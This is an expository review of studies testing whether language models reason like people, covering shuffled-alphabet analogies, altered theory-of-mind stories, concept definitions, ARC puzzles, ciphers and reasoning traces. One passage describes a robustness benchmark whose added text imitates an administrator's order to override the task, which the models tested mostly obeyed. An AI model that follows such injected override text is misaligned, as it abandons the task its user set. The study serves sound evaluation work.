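In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the same change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most problems of this kind. The psychologists concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training.

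A rival explanation was that GPT-3 had read the alphabet many times, and perhaps similar puzzles too. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested this by shuffling the alphabet. They put the new order at the start of the prompt and also changed the size of the step, so that a letter might move two places instead of one. GPT-3 was right less than 10% of the time on four of the six types of problem. Its accuracy held up on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, which don't require the solver to produce a letter that is not already in the string. The scores of 121 students stayed high throughout. The comparison with students mattered because Webb had expected people to find the altered problems much harder too.

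Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with an ordered list of symbols. They checked whether the models understood the new order by asking which letter came before or after another. GPT-4 answered these questions correctly at least 97% of the time.

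On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell when the alphabet changed, most steeply with symbols. This difference shrank on harder problems, in which the second string might also be longer, reversed or interrupted by irrelevant letters. With three such complications, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 20%, which left little room for either score to fall further.

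In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet to apply the change, and language models are known to be bad at counting items in a list. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs.

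One of their items shows what is at stake. It uses this shuffled alphabet:

| Places | Letters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | x y l k w b f z t |
| 10 to 18 | n j r q a h v g m |
| 19 to 26 | u o p d i c s e |

In the item, q a h v becomes q a h m. What does k w b f become?

1. Only the last letter changes, from v to m.
2. In the new alphabet, v is 16th and m is 18th, so the letter moves two places forward.
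3. The last letter of the second string, f, is 7th. Two places further on is t, so the answer is k w b t.

A solver who counted two places forward in the ordinary alphabet would answer k w b h, and one who put m at the end would answer k w b m. The item therefore separates three strategies by their answers. GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the positions, found the step of two, and answered k w b t.

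On 120 such problems, GPT-4 with code did about as well as roughly 200 people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. The results were nearly the same with a freshly shuffled alphabet, so GPT-4 had not memorized the published problems. On one type of problem, which required extending the string with the letter two places further along in the alphabet, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten wrong. It had run code to measure the step only in the one it got right. This is good evidence that finding letters' positions was an obstacle.

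Lewis and Mitchell answered that a person can solve the problem without knowing that v is the 16th letter. The person looks at the alphabet, sees that m comes two places after v, and finds the letter two places after f. This requires understanding what "next" means in an unfamiliar order, which the shuffling was meant to test. When asked directly, GPT-4 also almost always named the next letter correctly, so a general inability to find its place in the list can't explain all its failures. But this item uses steps of two, which are harder to find than the next letter, so the check doesn't fully answer the objection.

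In the experiment with code, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some of its gain may have come from that, and a fairer comparison would have let both versions write out their working. Counting was also evidently not the only source of difficulty, because the version with code got all 20 problems wrong in which it had to repair a faulty sequence, although 16 of those answers followed some other valid rule.

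Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments are harder to explain by counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills the gap in a grid such as

2 2 2
5 5 5
6 6 _

where each row repeats one digit. Webb's team had always left the gap at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, or kept it in place and replaced the digits with symbols. (The symbol version left out rules that depend on numerical order.)

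| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |
| *D* | | 38.9 points | 0.7 points |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original problems but far lower once the gap moved. The interval for that *D* runs from about 34 to 43 points, though it is somewhat too narrow because each person answered ten problems. GPT-4 easily found the gap when asked where it was. It may have done better with the gap at the end because it could then continue the text, as it was trained to do. Changing the symbols made little difference, so GPT-4 was not relying on familiar digits.

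Lewis and Mitchell also used 18 problems in which the solver chooses which of two stories is analogous to a third. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. When the researchers reworded the correct story so that it no longer matched the original sentence by sentence, GPT-4's score fell by 14 points and people's by 8. *D* is therefore about 5, but its interval, from −14 to 24, is too wide to support a conclusion.

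Each side established part of its case. Hodel and West, and Lewis and Mitchell, showed convincingly that GPT-3's success with the ordinary alphabet depended on that alphabet, because people's scores did not drop when the alphabet changed. GPT-3's success was therefore not evidence of a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find the relation between two unfamiliar strings when it could look up letters' positions and write out its reasoning, so its earlier failures don't prove that it lacked the concept. They did not show this for GPT-3, the subject of their original claim.

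### Stories about what other people believe

The cat puzzle that Peter Lee gave GPT-4 is a test of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. Michal Kosinski reported in early 2023 that GPT-3.5 passed such tests about as well as nine-year-old children. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, or so that the question was about someone who knew the truth.

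In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. In the other, the cat puzzle, Mark moves the cat while John is away. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" or to the cat's first location. These answers are right for the original stories but wrong for all the altered ones.

| Story | What the character believes | What she loves eating, or where he will look |
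|---|---|---|
| Bag, original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Cat, original | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
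| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 kept giving the answer that fits the famous version. The last row is especially informative because the story is almost unchanged. The model only has to say what the person who moved the cat believes.

Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should report that it is 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorized a table. This argument holds when anyone with the ability would get the failed case right. But a person who knows how to multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong without paper, so the evaluator still has to determine whether the machine failed because it lacks the method or because the problem gave it too much to keep track of.

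Ullman used only one wording of each change and did not give the altered stories to people, so *D* can't be calculated. He also had to correct an earlier version of the study, which reported that GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer about what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent. An extra space in the prompt had caused the wrong answer. The model gave chocolate a probability of 53% with the space and 36% without it. Evaluators therefore also need to test neutral changes, such as different spacing or names, to see how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.

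Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where models failed on the transparent containers. They used 14 stories, ran each 20 times, and added one missing inference at a time. In their main example, a transparent container of ice cream is labeled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

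| Addition to the story | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what it says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 56% |

Guessing between the two foods would give 50%, so GPT-4's answers were initially biased towards the label. Explaining what "transparent" means did not help, but saying that Anna recognized the contents helped a great deal. The last two rows are controls for that result, and show that a longer sentence or a mention of Anna's mental state could account for only part of the gain.

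Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognizes what is in it. That is a narrower failure than a complete lack of theory of mind. However, telling GPT-4 that Anna recognized the contents almost states her belief, and inferring her belief from what she can see is a large part of what the test was meant to measure. The 90% result mainly shows that GPT-4 could use a belief once the story supplied it.

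GPT-4 had difficulty with more than transparent containers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes tests of beliefs about other people's beliefs, in which GPT-4 and other large models passed the standard story but sometimes failed reworded versions.

### Defining a concept and applying it

Another way to alter a comprehension test is to keep the concept and change the task. Teachers often accept a correct definition as a sign of understanding, because people who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this holds for language models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

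The argument depends on how people misunderstand concepts. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore contain a "keystone", a set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation would get entirely right. If models can have misunderstandings that people never have, a model may pass the keystone even though its *f* differs from *f*\*.

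The experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions. The models were then asked to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognized that they didn't.

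The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they got about 27% of the classifications wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and they failed 40% of the time both at producing examples and at editing them. The reported "potemkin rate" is 0.40 for each of the last two tasks but 0.55 for classification, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that 1 would correspond to guessing. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in this test, was the best at classifying but tied for the worst at editing.

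In a separate test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it fit the concept. The rate of disagreement, doubled in the same way, ranged from 0.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which means GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. Another procedure had models write questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and mark the answers. On this one o3-mini also did badly, with a rate of 0.66. However, the procedure does not separate wrong answers from wrong marking. In the published example, Claude wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, because the two people share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then marked its answer as wrong.

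These results show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. The researchers' larger claim, that this pattern is impossible in people, rests on examples they thought no competent person would get wrong, but they did not give the tasks to people. The items on bias came from online posts labelled by behavioural scientists. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of persisting with something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it, might fail to spot it in a post about a family quarrel. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would have tested the claim.

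### If A beats B and B beats C

Rane and colleagues used controls from animal research to test GPT-4o on transitive inference, which means concluding that "A is greater than C" from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C". Psychologists have tested this ability in young children, and biologists have tested it in animals from rats to wasps. GPT-4o solved the simplest version every time. The researchers then gave it chains of seven items and varied the items.

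| Items | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals in their true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words whose order the model had to learn from feedback | 40% |

The true order is a poor test because a model can answer from what it knows about animals and ignore the premises. In the reversed order, that knowledge gives the wrong answer. If the prompt says that a mouse is bigger than a dog and a dog is bigger than an elephant, the mouse is the biggest according to the premises. A model that relied only on its knowledge would choose the elephant, and would get nearly every question wrong. GPT-4o answered 78% correctly, so it mostly followed the premises, with some interference from what it knew. Its accuracy rose with the random strings, which removed that interference.

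The last row comes from a task designed for animals, which works without any word for "bigger":

1. The experimenter picks seven unrelated words and secretly arranges them in an order, from A to G.
2. In each of 60 training trials, the model sees two neighbours in the order, such as C and D, and chooses one. The earlier word is always correct, and the model learns this from the feedback.
3. The experimenter then shows pairs that the model has never seen together, such as B and F.

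The test uses words from the middle because A was always right in training and G always wrong, so a subject could choose correctly in a pair containing either one by remembering which word had been right more often. B and F had each been right in some training pairs and wrong in others. GPT-4o learned the training pairs within three to five trials but did no better than chance on the new pairs.

Rane and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o had no general ability for transitive inference, but the failure can be read another way. Unlike "bigger than", which is transitive by its meaning, "was the correct choice against" need not be transitive. In rock, paper, scissors, paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, yet paper loses to scissors. The feedback doesn't establish that the words form an order, so a subject that draws no conclusion about B and F has not made a logical mistake. Animals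 that choose B may not be reasoning either, since learned associations account for their success in some models of animal learning. The test with reversed animals is better evidence, because its premises determine the answer.

### When an alteration is unfair

An alteration is fair if someone with the ability being tested would still give the answer the evaluator counts as right. An ambiguous problem may not meet this condition. In one of the shuffled-alphabet problems, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the new alphabetical order, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors when using code followed a valid alternative rule. For people in an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's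 study, the figure was 39%. Marking such answers as wrong understates the ability of both the model and the people.

Ullman's story about a cat in a transparent box has a milder version of this fault. It still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, which a reader could take as a hint that he hasn't noticed where the cat is, even though he could see it. A wrong answer is harder to excuse in the version where Sam fills the bag herself.

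Altering a problem can also make it harder in ways unrelated to the ability being tested. People's scores on the altered problem reveal this when the added difficulty affects them too. When Lewis and Mitchell combined symbol alphabets with one added complication, people's accuracy also dropped substantially, so a low score for GPT-4 on those problems is weak evidence about its ability to reason by analogy.

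But people's scores can't reveal a difficulty that only the model has. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of 100,100,100 + 999,999. A token may contain several digits, and if the tokenizer splits the two numbers at different places, digits with the same place value don't line up. Splitting numbers from right to left can greatly improve the model's arithmetic. People see single digits and don't have this problem, so *D* would be large even for a model that could add.

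Animal researchers have made the same kind of mistake. In early tests of whether dogs keep track of hidden objects, the experimenter carried a treat in a container, hid the treat somewhere else, and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they do have the ability. A drop in a model's score on changed questions is therefore most convincing when people's scores don't drop, the model passes a check that it understands the new set-up, and neutral changes don't affect its answers.

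### Whether newer models still fall

Most of these results concern models that are now far out of date. Ullman declined to publish a program for generating more stories because developers could train a model on its output without giving it theory of mind. He noted that his own paper would probably cause the same problem. A current model that passes his eight stories may have been trained on them, so a new test needs new alterations.

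In *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, Zhong, Song and Li (2026) reviewed 101 studies of creativity, reasoning, problem solving, memory and theory of mind, narrowed from 2,711 records in four databases. They chose 14 of the studies to test again on a newer model. Ten had found an ability weak or missing, and they repeated these to see whether the conclusion still held. For the other four, which had reported success, they made small changes to the questions, such as using new names, changing the order or adding irrelevant details.

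The review concludes that models often match or exceed people on the standard tasks, but do much worse when the format or wording changes or when they have to update information during a task. Only four studies went through the test with small changes, so this conclusion has less support than the number of papers reviewed suggests. It is also unclear how current the result is, because the abstract names the model as GPT-5.4 but the body of the English translation has GPT-4. The review excluded systems with tools or elaborate prompts, so it doesn't address Webb and colleagues' point that a model may succeed once it can run code.

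Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, measured how much change it takes to make a model fail. She turned 100 grade-school word problems into 4,473 altered ones. Six kinds of alteration left the answer the same:

- paraphrase
- spelling errors
- changed layout
- irrelevant sentences
- padding with inessential detail
- added instructions that conflict with the task

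Each came in five degrees of severity. In a seventh kind, the problem no longer had an answer, and the model was supposed to point this out. For every kind, Golsefid recorded the "collapse point", the lowest level *k* at which

accuracy at level *k* < 0.8 × accuracy on the originals.

A model that solves 95% of the original problems counts as collapsing when its score falls below 76%. The threshold depends on the model's starting score, so researchers can compare weak and strong models.

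The four models included o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The stronger models handled paraphrase, spelling errors and layout changes well, a clear improvement on GPT-3.5, which was affected by a double space. But all four did very badly when given conflicting instructions. They also did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer without flagging the premise. They were much better at detecting when a problem lacked essential information.

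The failures under conflicting instructions are weak evidence about reasoning. At the highest levels, the added text imitates an administrator's order to override the task. A model that obeys may still be able to solve the problem, so the alteration tests which instruction the model follows. The impossible premises are more informative. If a problem says that someone takes 15 eggs out of a box of 12 and asks how many are left, a model that answers "−3" has done the subtraction correctly without checking whether the situation is possible. People might make this mistake too, just as they overlook the wrong name in a question about Moses and the Ark, and testing a human group would show how often. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a high score on ordinary word problems means that a model has understood the situations they describe.

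## Looking past the answer to rules, errors and reasoning traces

When a model answers "−3" to the question about eggs, evaluators can infer the subtraction that produced the number, which they couldn't do from a mark of "wrong" alone. They can collect this kind of evidence without examining the network's internals by asking the model for the rule it used, looking for patterns in its wrong answers, or reading the trace it wrote before answering.

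### Asking for the rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created ARC in 2019, meant it to draw only on basic concepts that people share, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced an easier set, with each puzzle built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

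Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 ConceptARC test grids to three reasoning models. The models received each grid as rows of digits, one digit per colour, and had to return both the finished grid and the rule in plain English. (They also attempted the puzzles as images, with much lower scores.) The human answers came from an earlier study in which people saw the coloured grids. The researchers, who included Melanie Mitchell, then sorted the rules into three classes:

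- An intended rule captures the concept that the puzzle's designer had in mind.
- A correct but unintended rule fits all the demonstrations in some other way.
- An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest. In an invented row, 3 5 8, which stands for green, grey and cyan, each digit occurs once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. The rule fitted the demonstrations by this kind of coincidence, and it also gave the right answer to the test item. But if the row were 5 3 8, the middle digit would be 3 and the rule would still return 5. Someone looking at colours could not have come up with this rule, because colours have no numerical order.

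The table covers only the items on which the test-taker produced the right grid.

| Test-taker | Intended rule | Correct but unintended | Incorrect | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, all rules | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, classifiable rules only | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | |

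With these settings, o3 got 76% of the grids right and people got 73%, but o3 gave the intended rule for 73% of its correct grids and people for 91% of theirs. This gap suggests that grid accuracy alone overstates o3's ability at abstraction relative to people's.

The human figure leaves out nearly a fifth of the rules, which were missing or too unclear to judge. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the figure would fall to 74%, the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could well be smaller than 18 points. Part of the gap may also come from the format, since only the models saw digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. But they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from a high score, and that argument doesn't depend on why the models used the digits. Classifying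 the rules also took some judgement. When four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, each pair agreed on an average of 85% of them.

### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model could solve a puzzle in one way and describe a different way. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each rule matched the grid given with it, even when the grid was wrong. The two matched in 98% of cases for o3, 94% for Gemini and 92% for Claude.

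This check is weaker than it looks for the cases that matter most. When a model states an unintended rule and gives the right grid, the intended rule would usually have produced the same grid, so the match can't show which of the two the model followed. The wrong grids say more. From the published percentages one can work out how often o3's grid was right after each kind of rule:

| o3's stated rule | Number of items | Grid right |
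|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 96% |
| Correct but unintended | 137 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 35% |

If o3 had mostly solved the puzzles in the intended way and then described the rule oddly, its grids should have been correct about as often when it stated an unintended rule as when it stated an intended one. Some of the difference could arise because harder puzzles make both the rule and the grid worse. Still, these figures are a better reason than the match rate to treat the stated rules as informative.

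A stated rule also describes a single attempt, not a settled strategy. When the researchers ran 48 of the items three times each, o3's rule fell into the same class every time for only 54% of them. To find out whether Claude really sorts digits in the middle-colour puzzle, an evaluator would have to give it many rows like 5 3 8, for which the two rules give different answers.

### Newer models and ARC-AGI-2

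Scores on these puzzles have risen steeply since then. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor to ARC, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in it was solved by at least two members of the public. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, estimates from the same testing that the average participant solved 53% or less. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score among commercial models verified by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, with 37.6%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a result from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

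These scores count correct grids, so they don't show which rules the models found. Nobody seems to have repeated the ConceptARC rule test on models of this generation. The team tried a simpler check on GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". In two runs, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67% on the original ARC puzzles, and from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The digits are only labels, so a solver that attends to shapes and positions shouldn't need them. But the network may split the symbols into tokens differently, as it can with long numbers, which could explain part of the drop.

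In the closest follow-up, *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, write the rule as a Python program that could be run on hundreds of new grids. Running the program removes the need to judge wording and catches a rule that works on the demonstrations by luck. It doesn't show whether a model thinks in terms of objects or cells, because a program that counts cells passes if it produces the right grids.

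Each model also had to use the rule in four other ways: judging whether examples followed it, making up a new example, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. On the old public ARC puzzles, the three models named above got 84–89% of the ordinary test grids right, but the five models each passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand, the models' programs were right 6–25% of the time. Those puzzles are harder, though, and the models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, so the figures understate what the models could do.

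*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict rules they have correctly written down. When a model had written a correct program for one of the public puzzles but failed another test on it, the failed answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer disagrees with a correct program almost by definition. It would be more informative to know how often a model with a correct program fails the other tests. The models also did each test in a new conversation, so a model that failed may have inferred a different rule the second time instead of ignoring the one it had written down.

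Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each for *ConceptARC at Scale*. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. This could happen because the model often inferred rules that work only on some grids, or because it found the right rules but made mistakes in applying them. A model that always found the right rule but had an independent 10% chance of error on each grid would solve all ten in only about 35% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state their rules, which might have separated the two explanations.

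### Ciphers and probable answers

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, Mitchell advises anyone whose model scores 88% to look at the 12% it got wrong. Her example is *Embers of autoregression*, which argues that a model's training to predict text affects everything it does. If so, a model should do better on a task when the right answer is probable text, even if the steps are the same.

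Shift ciphers make a good test. Encoding a message with a shift of 13 means replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, and decoding it means moving each letter back 13 places.

| Coded message | Decoded message |
|---|---|
| gur png fng | the cat sat |
| gur png fnq | the cat sad |

The two messages differ only in the last letter, and turning q into d takes as much work as turning g into t. A program that only shifts letters would decode both equally easily, but a system that also uses common patterns in English might write "sat" for both.

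This can be put in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(answer | code) ∝ *P*(code | answer) × *P*(answer).

The first factor on the right reflects how well the system has learned the cipher, and the second how common the answer is as text. Suppose a model has learned the cipher poorly, so that the letter q favours "sad" over "sat" by only 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "sat" by 50 to 1. The odds for "sad" are then 20 to 50, and the model is right 29% of the time. If q favoured "sad" by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 20 to 1 and the model would be right 95% of the time. The bias towards probable text should therefore weaken as a model masters the task.

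McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. When its answers were far off, they were often well-known sayings or quotations.

Other errors had a different cause. In one message GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the correct word was "decision". "Decision" is the more common word, so a preference for probable text can't explain the mistake. The prompt contained words about ciphers and decoding, and these influenced GPT-4's answer. An accuracy score would not distinguish this error from a misplaced proverb.

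The comparison shows that GPT-4 was not simply shifting letters. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 differed from people, who also read what they expect to see and so overlook misprints.

Writing out the steps might remove the effect, since a model that decodes one letter at a time has less need to guess the whole phrase. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested this with all 25 possible shifts and five levels of answer probability. It included a version of the task with numbers in place of letters as a control, because a model that succeeds with numbers and fails with letters can evidently do the arithmetic.

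Reasoning models allowed a more direct test. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the experiments on OpenAI's o1, the first widely available model of this kind. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 also did better on probable answers when decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with the ones before them, and reversing a list of words. It tended to write longer reasoning traces when the answer was improbable, but the extra reasoning did not eliminate the gap in accuracy. o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4, as one would expect if models favor probable text less as they master a task. Today's models may have mastered these ciphers so well that the effect no longer shows, in which case an evaluator would need a harder task to test for it.

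### Rebuilding the rule behind a wrong answer

A wrong ARC grid contains more information than a wrong word, because a solver who misunderstood the rule will usually produce a grid that fits the misunderstanding. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) notes that people's errors on such problems often trace back to plausible hypotheses about the rule. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found a way to reconstruct these hypotheses from thousands of wrong answers:

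1. They start with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. They show a language model this program and a wrong grid that someone produced, and ask it for sets of small changes to the program.
3. A computer runs each altered program and keeps only those that reproduce the wrong grid exactly.

In one puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead. This rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so people who gave this answer may have settled on a rule before checking all the examples.

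The method reproduced 49% of the human errors analysed, and between 51% and 63% of the errors made by two open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B. The altered programs were usually shorter than the correct ones. Because the procedure tends to produce short programs anyway, LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct grids as a control and measured how much further the programs for wrong grids shrank. They then had a language model sort the errors into types. The most common type, in people and both models, was applying the right operation based on the wrong feature, as in the example with the rightmost shape.

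| Model and reasoning effort | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening of programs for wrong answers | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low | 25% | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B made fewer and less crude mistakes. Its wrong rules were closer in length to the correct ones, and fewer of its errors could not be classified. People solved 60% of the problems on their first attempt. A statistical classifier could distinguish their errors from those of the weaker configurations, but not reliably from those of the two strongest.

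The best of these models tend to fail on different puzzles from people. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's, puzzle by puzzle, was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. If people and models searched for rules in the same way, they should have failed on the same puzzles. Also, a program that reproduces a wrong grid shows only what the solver may have done. For a typical human error that the method could reproduce, it found two different programs, and for about half of the errors it found none.

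### Reading the trace like a think-aloud protocol

Psychologists who study problem solving often ask people to say what they are thinking while they work. They divide the transcript, called a think-aloud protocol, into steps and label each one, for example as setting a subgoal or checking a result. A reasoning trace looks much like a think-aloud protocol, but the model writes it without being asked.

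The largest comparison so far is by Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew up a list of 28 cognitive elements in four groups:

- properties that valid reasoning should have
- executive control, which includes monitoring one's own progress
- ways of organizing information
- operations that transform it

They looked for these elements in about 192,000 traces from 18 models and in 54 traces from people thinking aloud. The models tended to fall back on rigid step-by-step processing on poorly defined problems, where a more varied approach would have helped. People used abstraction more than the models did.

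The presence of an element predicted a correct answer better in people than in models, possibly because a model can write "let me check this" without the check having much effect. But the comparison used only 54 human traces, against 192,000 from models. If half of the human traces contain an element, the 95% interval for that share is about 37% to 63%, and estimates for any one kind of problem are even less precise. An element can also correlate with success without causing it, for instance if it appears mostly on easy problems. Kargupta and colleagues partly tested this by prompting models to follow the reasoning structures associated with success, which improved their performance on complex problems.

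### Trace length and human thinking time

Counting the tokens in a trace, unlike labelling its steps, doesn't require anyone to interpret the text. Several groups have asked whether models produce their longest traces on the problems that take people longest.

Long questions are an obvious complication, since they take longer to read and may also lead to longer traces. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the best explanation, the length of an item correlated with people's response times at 0.67. The researchers therefore used partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable accounts for:

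*r*(xy·z) = (*r*(xy) − *r*(xz)*r*(yz)) / √((1 − *r*(xz)²)(1 − *r*(yz)²)).

Here *x* is trace length, *y* is response time and *z* is item length. The real correlation between response time and item length is 0.67. If trace length correlated with response time at 0.5 and with item length at 0.6, the partial correlation would be only about 0.17, so most of the apparent agreement would come from item length. In the actual data, the relationship between trace length and response time remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B after this correction.

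Moderation decisions gave a similar result. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had people and six reasoning models judge pairs of posts containing slurs. When both posts used the same slur, people took 31% longer, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer.

Other results suggest that the similarity between trace length and human effort is limited. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 invented words and found that o4-mini wrote more on the items that slowed people down, but it found no general correspondence across the models. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) varied the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models and found that this did not change how closely their trace lengths matched human effort. If the match came from a shared way of thinking, one might expect more reasoning to affect it.

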